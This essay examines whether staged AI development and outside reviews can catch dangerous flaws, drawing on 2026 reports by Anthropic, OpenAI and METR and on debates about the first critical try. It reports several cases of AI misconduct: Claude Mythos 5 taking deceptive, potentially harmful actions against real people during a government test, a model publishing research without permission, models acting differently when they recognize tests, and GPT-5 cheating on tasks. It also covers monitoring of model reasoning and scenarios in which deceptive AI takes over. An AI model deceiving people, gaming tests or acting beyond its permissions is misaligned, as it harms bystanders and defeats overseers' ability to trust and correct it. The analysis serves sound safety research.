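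At Anthropic, filters meant to catch help with biological weapons were switched off for months on exchanges with contractors. The company disclosed this in its August Risk Report, which also raised a risk rating. These disclosures suggest the report was not written only to reassure readers. In Boehm's terms, Anthropic had identified the risk and planned for it, but the plan was not in effect for some of its traffic. A safety argument based on a safeguard's design therefore needs regular checks that the safeguard is running.

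A third problem emerged in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. The model took deceptive and potentially harmful actions against real people who were not involved in the test. The institute says no harm resulted, and Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Anthropic has said that in its own incidents, Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning" and held on to an initial belief that it was in a simulation. The institute's findings suggest that this cannot be the whole explanation. When the institute replayed its scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

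These incidents also complicate the comparison with prototypes. When TRW built a prototype to measure response times, the worst possible outcome was a disappointing result. A test of a capable AI agent can harm people if the sandbox fails or the agent has access to the internet. The test therefore needs its own review beforehand, including a decision about what the model can access.

### Crossing Anthropic's acceleration threshold

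Anthropic's threshold for automated research is based on a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In the public version of its August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its work "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

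METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models in use on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR calculated from one indicator in the private report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

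Measurement alone could not have settled the question. METR later estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. It also reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

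When the uncertainty is this large, whether the threshold counts as crossed depends on the burden of proof. A company that must show it is below two would have had to declare the threshold crossed in August, while one that acts only when it is clearly above two could have waited much longer. Anthropic had also revised the threshold since its previous Risk Report, so readers could not compare the two reports directly.

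A doubling matters more than it may seem, because it implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her reasoning can be applied to Anthropic's own illustration of a doubled rate, an 81-fold gain in effective scale in one year:

1. If computing power still grows only threefold, as in a normal year, efficiency must grow 27-fold, which is three normal years of progress.
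2. Cotra assumes that discoveries depend equally on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments. The rate of discovery then rises with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times as much labor.

Cotra estimates a range of four to nine times as much labor, which she raises to about ten because each further improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain from using internal models. Both figures are rough, since the model behind Cotra's figure is very simple and people often misjudge their own productivity. But if they are approximately right, the company can do a lot of research while a reviewer is still reading about the previous model.

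The public learned that Anthropic had crossed the threshold through the company's preparations to sell shares. In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that it already had. Anthropic then stated in an amended filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold. Securities law may have helped bring about this disclosure, since a company that misleads investors about a material risk can face lawsuits.

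Crossing the threshold did not automatically stop anything, which the policy allows. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before the amended filing. The training delay and the 14-day wait followed within three weeks. The wait directly addresses the danger that the threshold describes, but Anthropic adopted it voluntarily and can drop it. The threshold seems to have worked as a warning that added to the pressure on the company to act.

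### What outside reviewers may see and publish

Outside reviewers gained much better access to both companies in the autumn of 2026, though the terms vary considerably.

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of misalignment risk at Anthropic (October 20) | The internal Risk Report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review; it redacted nothing |
| METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic (November 5) | Internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had |
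| METR staff embedded at Anthropic (announced October 15) | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI (November) | Within a scope agreed with each | They publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not alter their conclusions. Even an unused right to veto can influence a review, because reviewers may avoid saying things that would provoke a veto. Anthropic gave up that right over METR's embedded staff.

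The acceleration assessment was more in-depth, with METR devoting the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it from August 12 to October 29. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

The bigger problem was that Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, since publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the danger. But the removals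 mean readers have to trust METR's judgment on the questions that matter most. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

Johnson reports that Anthropic has also embedded SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. The terms Anthropic announced in October give evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

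Reviewers also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On October 9, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, told the Associated Press that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

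We can't tell from the public evidence which account is right. A company is entitled to protect secrets even from a reviewer, and employees who share too much may endanger security. But whichever account is right, other staff who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably tell it less. The following month, OpenAI made METR one of its embedded assessors, which gives staff an approved channel, at least within the agreed scope.

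### Does the next model wait for the last review?

In the missile defense program, the agency bought interceptors before testing their design. Anthropic's calendar for the second half of 2026 shows a milder form of the same overlap.

| Date (2026) | Review of the July models | New models |
|---|---|---|
| July 15 | Cut-off date for the Risk Report | |
| August | Anthropic publishes the report; METR begins its assessment | |
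| September | METR continues | Claude Opus 5.5 released |
| October | METR publishes its misalignment review | Claude Haiku 5.5 released |
| November 5 | METR publishes its findings on automated research | |
| November 9 | | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 released |
| November | | Original start date for the next pretraining run |

METR published its full findings on the July models 113 days after the cut-off date. By then, Anthropic had released two newer models and was four days from releasing two more. At twice the old rate of progress, 113 days brings as much development as more than seven months did before. The findings could hardly have affected the November launches. Without the training delay, the next pretraining run would have started at about the time METR published.

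So work on the next model starts before outsiders have finished reviewing the last one. Anthropic's own reviews may keep up better, since the company delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it tested it further. This put a check at the point where exposure to the model's risks begins. But the public doesn't know which model it was, how long the restriction lasted or what test result would have lifted it.

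OpenAI's schedule was also tight. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September and had developed GPT-6.1 far enough to reject it by September 28, so it was almost certainly developing the second model before it had finished the safety work on the first. Such overlap is normal in software, where a company can fix a fault in the next version. It is riskier if a fault in the first model also affects the second, which could happen when a company uses the first to help build the second or trains both in the same flawed environment.

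The overlap did no visible harm in Anthropic's case, since METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. If METR had disagreed, its warning would have come after staff had used those models for months, including for research on their successors. A 14-day wait would have been too short to prevent this. Waiting for the outside reviewers to report would have worked, but at METR's current speed it would have meant pausing that use for most of a quarter.

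Companies could shorten the wait by giving reviewers earlier access. METR's embedded staff can start examining a model during training instead of waiting for a finished report, much as TRW spread its formal tests across several builds. More reviewers would also help, because METR's small staff now works inside both companies.

### How far a short, redacted record can go

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is enough to show that a leading company will sometimes cancel a finished model after a bad safety test, so these reviews are not only for show. Reviews can also miss a serious problem for months, as happened with OpenAI's shared message board.

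It is hard to establish how often companies stop a model and how often they go ahead despite serious doubts, because they have much more reason to announce the first than the second. Without a count of the close decisions that ended in approval, nobody can calculate how often a bad result leads to a stop. Nobody can observe what a canceled model would have done either, so a correct decision to cancel leaves no evidence of the harm it prevented.

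As with the shuttle's flights, the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. If a company released 20 models without a catastrophe, the chance of one from each release could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. This calculation assumes that all the models are equally dangerous, but later models are more capable, so the early releases are even weaker evidence about them.

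Anthropic redacts details that could help rivals move faster, but those details are also the best evidence of how fast Anthropic itself is moving. As AI does more of the research, the public may therefore learn less about the fastest-growing risk.

The January decision is a better test than most past decisions because Anthropic announced in advance that it might extend the delay. If Anthropic states what its security and alignment tests had to show, publishes the results and lets METR say whether they met the standard, outsiders will be able to judge whether it chose when to begin training based on the evidence or on its schedule.

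## Arguments from theory: staging when a failure cannot be undone

No AI company has yet caused an irreversible catastrophe, so the companies' record can't show how well staged development works when one is possible. Most of the evidence on that question is theoretical. Supporters of iteration argue that developers learn how to make the next model safe by studying the current one. Critics answer that this works only for mistakes that people can see and survive.

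### The case for learning from each model

OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can perform any cognitive task at least as well as a person, to arrive in a single leap. By March 2025, when it published *How we think about safety and alignment*, it saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The company reasoned that if progress came in a leap, developers could only practice by treating weak models as if they were dangerous, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it initially withheld GPT-2. If progress is continuous, they can release the current system, watch how people use and misuse it, and apply the lessons to the next one. This approach, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, also gives society time to adapt.

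OpenAI describes the lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, criticized the post for favoring release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A slow or hidden harm would not produce such evidence in time.

Iterative deployment also differs from staged capability development. A company can release models often while making each one far stronger than the last, or it can take small steps in training and release none of the resulting models.

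Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes a related argument about research. Anthropic thought methods for finding and fixing safety problems would be very hard to plan in advance, so researchers would have to develop them by trial and error on real models. It also thought this work needed the most capable models, because large models differ from small ones and abilities can change suddenly and unpredictably with scale. That is a good reason to study large models, but it also weakens the case for iteration, because the safety of one model is then weaker evidence that the next will be safe.

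Anthropic also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios, in which nobody can control very capable AI, might look like optimistic ones until such AI exists. This limits what a run of good reviews can prove. Suppose someone gives the pessimistic scenario a 20 percent chance. If clean test results are equally likely in the pessimistic and optimistic scenarios, they leave that chance at 20 percent. If they are half as likely in the pessimistic scenario, they lower it to about 11 percent. A review helps distinguish the two scenarios only if it includes tests that an uncontrollable model would be more likely to fail than a controllable one.

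OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where the method worked. OpenAI gave some staff monitored access to one of its models, which could work alone for very long periods, and soon saw unwanted behavior that earlier tests had missed. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and began monitoring whole sessions instead of single actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

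This is close to what Boehm intended, because the first exposure was small and the pause led to repairs. But the replay covered only a few situations the company already knew about, so it is weak evidence about new kinds of failure. In one of the original incidents, the model published research results on a public website without permission. OpenAI took them down quickly, but too late to stop other people from seeing them and using them in their work. Nobody was hurt, but a company could not take back a stolen model or a weapon design either.

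### How the loop can fail

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) observes that people are good at fixing problems they can see. If iteration can make AI safe, he argues, humanity will probably survive, so anyone trying to prevent extinction should concentrate on the cases where it can't. Two of these cases were already familiar: a jump in capabilities so sudden that developers have to get the first dangerous system right on the first try, and a model that behaves well in order to deceive them. Wentworth thinks some less dramatic failures are more robust.

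One difficulty Wentworth describes is that organizations hide problems from themselves. In his example, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They stop the software from reporting errors, so the dashboard looks better while customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings supply the rewards, has the same effect because it removes faults that the raters notice and favors those they overlook.

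He is probably right about the direction of this effect, but its size matters too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has 100 faults and raters can see 80 of them. Training removes 70 and changes the other ten so that raters no longer notice them. The raters now see no faults, although 30 remain. The model is safer, but the raters can no longer measure how safe it is. Whether the training was worthwhile depends on whether the worst faults are among the 30.

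OpenAI's experience counts against the most pessimistic version of this argument. OpenAI found that when a model did better on the tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use. But passing a test is weaker evidence of safety once developers have trained the model to pass it, so a review also needs tests that were not used in training.

Developers may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines an AI system that designs a cheap fusion generator. The generator works perfectly, and nobody asks whether people could easily turn it into a bomb. More testing of the generator wouldn't prompt the question. Asking another AI system what to worry about helps only if people can check its answer, which may require knowledge they don't have.

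His example of slow feedback is leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly and harmed people's brains over decades. But some evidence of harm was available early. Workers making the additive died in the 1920s, and public health experts warned about the wider danger at the time. The companies and the government did not act, so a better feedback loop would have helped less than a gate at which someone was willing to stop the additive's use.

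Wentworth's main argument is weak where it assumes that if iteration can solve the problem, people will probably solve it. The Army's planners went ahead even though they had been warned that their vehicles depended on immature technology. Iteration can also work to varying degrees, because feedback can be faster or slower, and researchers can sometimes turn a question they can't test into one they can. His argument is better read as a list of conditions that a review process has to meet.

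### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the best-known argument against relying on iteration in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can't let a model do lethal things and then correct it, so they have to train and test it at a level where its mistakes are survivable.
2. Someone will eventually run a model at a level where they are not.
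3. A more capable model has new options, so problems may appear that weaker models never had.
4. If a model at that level has the wrong goals, it kills everyone, and nobody can try again.

Yudkowsky thinks the problem is solvable in principle. He expects people could solve it in about a hundred years if they had unlimited retries.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) accepts that developers must succeed on the first critical try, but objects to the idea that they can learn nothing useful from earlier experiments and failures. Yudkowsky concedes in his essay that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, so the two disagree about how much of that information will still apply on the critical try.

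Christiano thinks most of it will, because developers will keep training their models as ability gradually increases. Nothing in current methods requires them to train a weak model and then rely on it at a far higher level of ability. This is a strong reply to the third step, and it supports small stages. But some problems depend on a model's opportunities as well as its ability. Yudkowsky suggests that a model might first get a real chance to overpower its developers only at a dangerous level of ability. A small increase in ability could create that chance, and the previous model's good behavior would be a poor guide to the new model's behavior even though the previous model was almost as capable.

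They also disagree about deception. Yudkowsky guesses that about half of the problems of superintelligence would first appear after models had begun to deceive their developers. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance. If they solve it, he argues, they can study the later problems too, and if they fail, the later problems hardly matter. This reply works if researchers can tell whether they have solved deception. If they wrongly believe they have, every later review will contain the same error.

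Christiano also wrote that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could probably speed up alignment research greatly as well. AI may already have doubled the pace at Anthropic, where METR found progress at about twice its earlier rate. Its ability to greatly speed up alignment research looks less certain. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI can still help with safety problems that have checkable answers, but choosing what to test requires judgment, which seems to be improving more slowly than coding.

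Christiano concedes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so events won't force them to solve it before it is too late. This concession matters more for safety frameworks than any of these disputes. TRW had to deal with its slow system because the customer could see the problem and would have had to pay for it, but a model with a hidden dangerous flaw might sell very well. Christiano concludes that having to succeed on the first critical try makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but has a smaller effect on the scientific one.

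### Five steps or one

An example with illustrative figures shows when staging helps. Suppose that raising a model to full capability in one jump carries a 10 percent chance of a dangerous flaw, and that a review catches 90 percent of flaws, which the developer then repairs. The chance that a flaw remains is 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent.

Suppose the developer takes five steps, each with a 2 percent chance of adding a flaw, and reviews the whole model after each step. The result depends on what happens to the flaws a review misses.

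| Assumption | Chance of a flaw at full capability |
|---|---|
| One jump and one review | 1% |
| Five steps; missed flaws show themselves, and the developer repairs them before the next step | 0.2% |
| Five steps; missed flaws stay silent, but each review is independent | About 0.2% |
| Five steps; missed flaws stay silent, and half of them are in a blind spot that all reviews share | About 0.6% |
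| Five steps; missed flaws stay silent, and all of them are in a shared blind spot | 1% |

If missed flaws become apparent, only one from the last step can survive, and the chance of that is 2 percent × 10 percent, or 0.2 percent. If they stay hidden and the reviews are independent, a flaw from the first step has to get past five reviews and a flaw from the last step only one. The total is 2 percent × (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.00001), or about 0.22 percent. If all the reviews miss the same 10 percent of flaws, five steps are no better than one.

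When half of the missed flaws are in the blind spot, those flaws account for 0.5 percentage points of the remaining 0.6 percent. Dividing the work into 20 steps would hardly help, because every review would still miss them. The developer might catch them with a different kind of review, such as one that examines a model's internal workings as well as its answers, or one by outsiders who choose their own tests.

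The 0.2 percent figure also excludes failures at earlier steps. Each of the five reviews has a 0.2 percent chance of missing a new flaw, so the chance of missing at least one is about 1 percent. Staging moves most of those failures to lower levels of capability, which helps only if they are survivable there. If irreversible harm becomes possible at the third step, a flaw missed at the third, fourth or fifth step can cause it, and the risk is about 0.6 percent even when missed flaws become apparent. There may therefore be several critical tries, and a developer may not know when the first one begins.

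The steps may not be equally dangerous either. If half of the original 10 percent risk comes from the last step, the chance of a remaining flaw rises from 0.2 to 0.5 percent. Staging therefore works best when danger grows as gradually as the plan assumes.

### Do the flaws of current models show themselves?

Many flaws do become visible. In the summer of 2026, developers at several companies noticed that their models had taken unauthorized actions, and faults in OpenAI's long-running model appeared under limited use. These incidents support Christiano's view that weaker systems will cause visible trouble before stronger ones can cause a catastrophe. But because people can count only the flaws they find, the incidents can't show how many went unnoticed.

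The clearest reason to expect a shared blind spot is that models can recognize tests. If a model behaves differently whenever it suspects a test, repeating the test isn't an independent check. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, often wrote during safety tests that it was probably being tested. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal signals linked to that suspicion, the model's behavior got somewhat worse in some of the tests, so the original results had made it look a little safer than it was.

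Evaluators can look for this problem. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote out during its tests. The review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Test scores alone had not been enough, and METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. The approach also depends on a model's written reasoning accurately reflecting what the model is doing. If the reasoning stops being accurate, every review that relies on it can miss the same problems.

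The evidence on sudden changes is mixed. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025. By August, several companies had completed training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, and he saw somewhat faster progress but no very large jumps. That supports OpenAI's picture of continuous improvement.

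What a model can do may change suddenly even when its average performance improves smoothly. Suppose a harmful task has 20 stages and a model has to complete them all. If it succeeds at each stage 80 percent of the time, it completes the whole task about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent per stage it completes the task 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent of the time. A developer that tests only the whole task would see almost no successes and then a sudden jump. Testing the stages separately would give it some warning.

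Researchers can use smaller models to predict a larger model's general performance better than its particular dangers. Anthropic points out that researchers can predict how a model improves with more data and computing power, but the company couldn't forecast dangerous abilities well enough to keep its sixfold safety buffer. Trials on smaller models, such as OpenAI's in August 2026, can show whether a safeguard works at all, but they can't rule out a problem that first appears at the larger scale.

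Progress has been smooth so far, but it may not stay smooth once AI does most of the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did, but he is only moderately more confident than before that progress would then keep accelerating. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. Some improvements in training methods may also appear only at larger scales, which would make progress depend on building larger systems.

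### Step size and the time between reviews

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, provide the best current estimate of how fast the steps are growing. They measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that it completes half the time. On METR's largely software-based tasks, this is doubling about every 3.6 months. Between two reviews it therefore grows by a factor of

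2^(time between reviews ÷ doubling time)

Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. The table shows how much growth would occur during the same waiting period at each rate.

| Time between reviews | Doubling in 210 days | Doubling in 135 days | Doubling in 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.05-fold | 1.07-fold | 1.09-fold |
| Six weeks | 1.15-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
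| Six months | 1.8-fold | 2.6-fold | 3.2-fold |

A company that waits the full six months Anthropic's policy allows between Risk Reports now takes a much larger step between reviews than it would have a few years ago. To limit each step to a 1.5-fold increase in task length at the current rate, it would need a review about every two months. METR's full findings on Anthropic's July models took 113 days, long enough for task length to double. The company would therefore need faster outside reviews or have to stop and wait for them.

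Tying reviews to the size of the step would be safer than tying them to the calendar, but task length is an imperfect measure of danger. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available scale of AI ability has units of equal size. A benchmark can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks might matter little, while going from 16 to 32 hours might let a model complete an entire cyberattack.

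The 50 percent success rate is also arbitrary. A model that succeeds at a harmful task only 5 percent of the time can still be dangerous if its user can try repeatedly. In 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 92 percent.

Progress measurements also cover only some abilities. The research group Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, and warned that it might not extend to other abilities. A model could therefore improve quickly at software while its knowledge of biology hardly changed, or the reverse. Task length also does not measure what a model tends to do with its abilities or how well the company's safeguards work.

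The length of the tasks a model can complete is still relevant to danger, because a model that works longer without help has more opportunities to do harm before anyone intervenes. OpenAI saw this with its long-running model, which kept working where earlier models had stopped. But the measure is taking more work to maintain. Having two skilled people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of work, and the tasks must get longer as the models improve. A company could use a rise in task length to trigger a review, and then use tests of specific dangers to decide whether to continue.

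### Competition and legal limits

Staging takes time, and a developer with close rivals may not have much. Yudkowsky guessed that five other developers would gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the first. A careful developer that stops at a weak, safe model would therefore not prevent the disaster.

Competition can also make the reviews worse. In the five-step example, suppose the developer hurries and each review catches only half of the flaws. Even if missed flaws become apparent and the developer repairs them in time, the chance of a flaw at full capability is 2 percent × 50 percent, or 1 percent, which is no better than one thorough review after a single jump. If missed flaws remain hidden, five rushed reviews are worse than that single review, with a chance of about 1.9 percent.

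A single developer can remove only part of the total risk by staging. Suppose four developers each take a single jump with a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic flaw. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3.9 percent. If one of them lowers its own risk to 0.2 percent by staging, the total falls to 3.2 percent. If all four do, it falls to 0.8 percent. This assumes that the risks are independent and that staging works as well as it does in the favorable cases.

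Amodei hopes that good practice will spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which job candidates choose a company for its safety practices and rivals copy those practices to compete for staff. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Competition for staff could plausibly spread practices that attract employees and are easy to adopt. It is less likely to make a rival accept months of delay, which is why he also wants legislation.

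A law in one country would leave foreign competitors free to continue. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that American limits would slow China down too. Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from or steal, and weaker methods to steal. That would reduce the advantage they gained from an American slowdown, though they could still make progress on their own.

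The most relevant American proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would let CAISI, the federal government's AI testing center, require companies to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could instead limit the inputs to development, and could require meaningful human oversight. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before both internal and external deployment. The proposal comes closer to staged capability development than any of the companies' frameworks, and it would let someone outside the company, the Commerce Secretary, block a release.

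A limit on capability growth would need a scale for measuring capability, and Lewis's argument suggests that any scale will be disputed. Computing power is easier to measure, but it accounts for only part of progress. By Anthropic's illustrative figures, freezing computing power for a year would still leave a threefold gain from efficiency. Efficiency could grow much faster as AI takes over more of the research. If Davidson is right that experiments may run short of computing power, limiting how much computing power companies use for research would also slow efficiency gains.

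The draft's timing is a more immediate problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. At METR's current doubling time, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow 32-fold before then.
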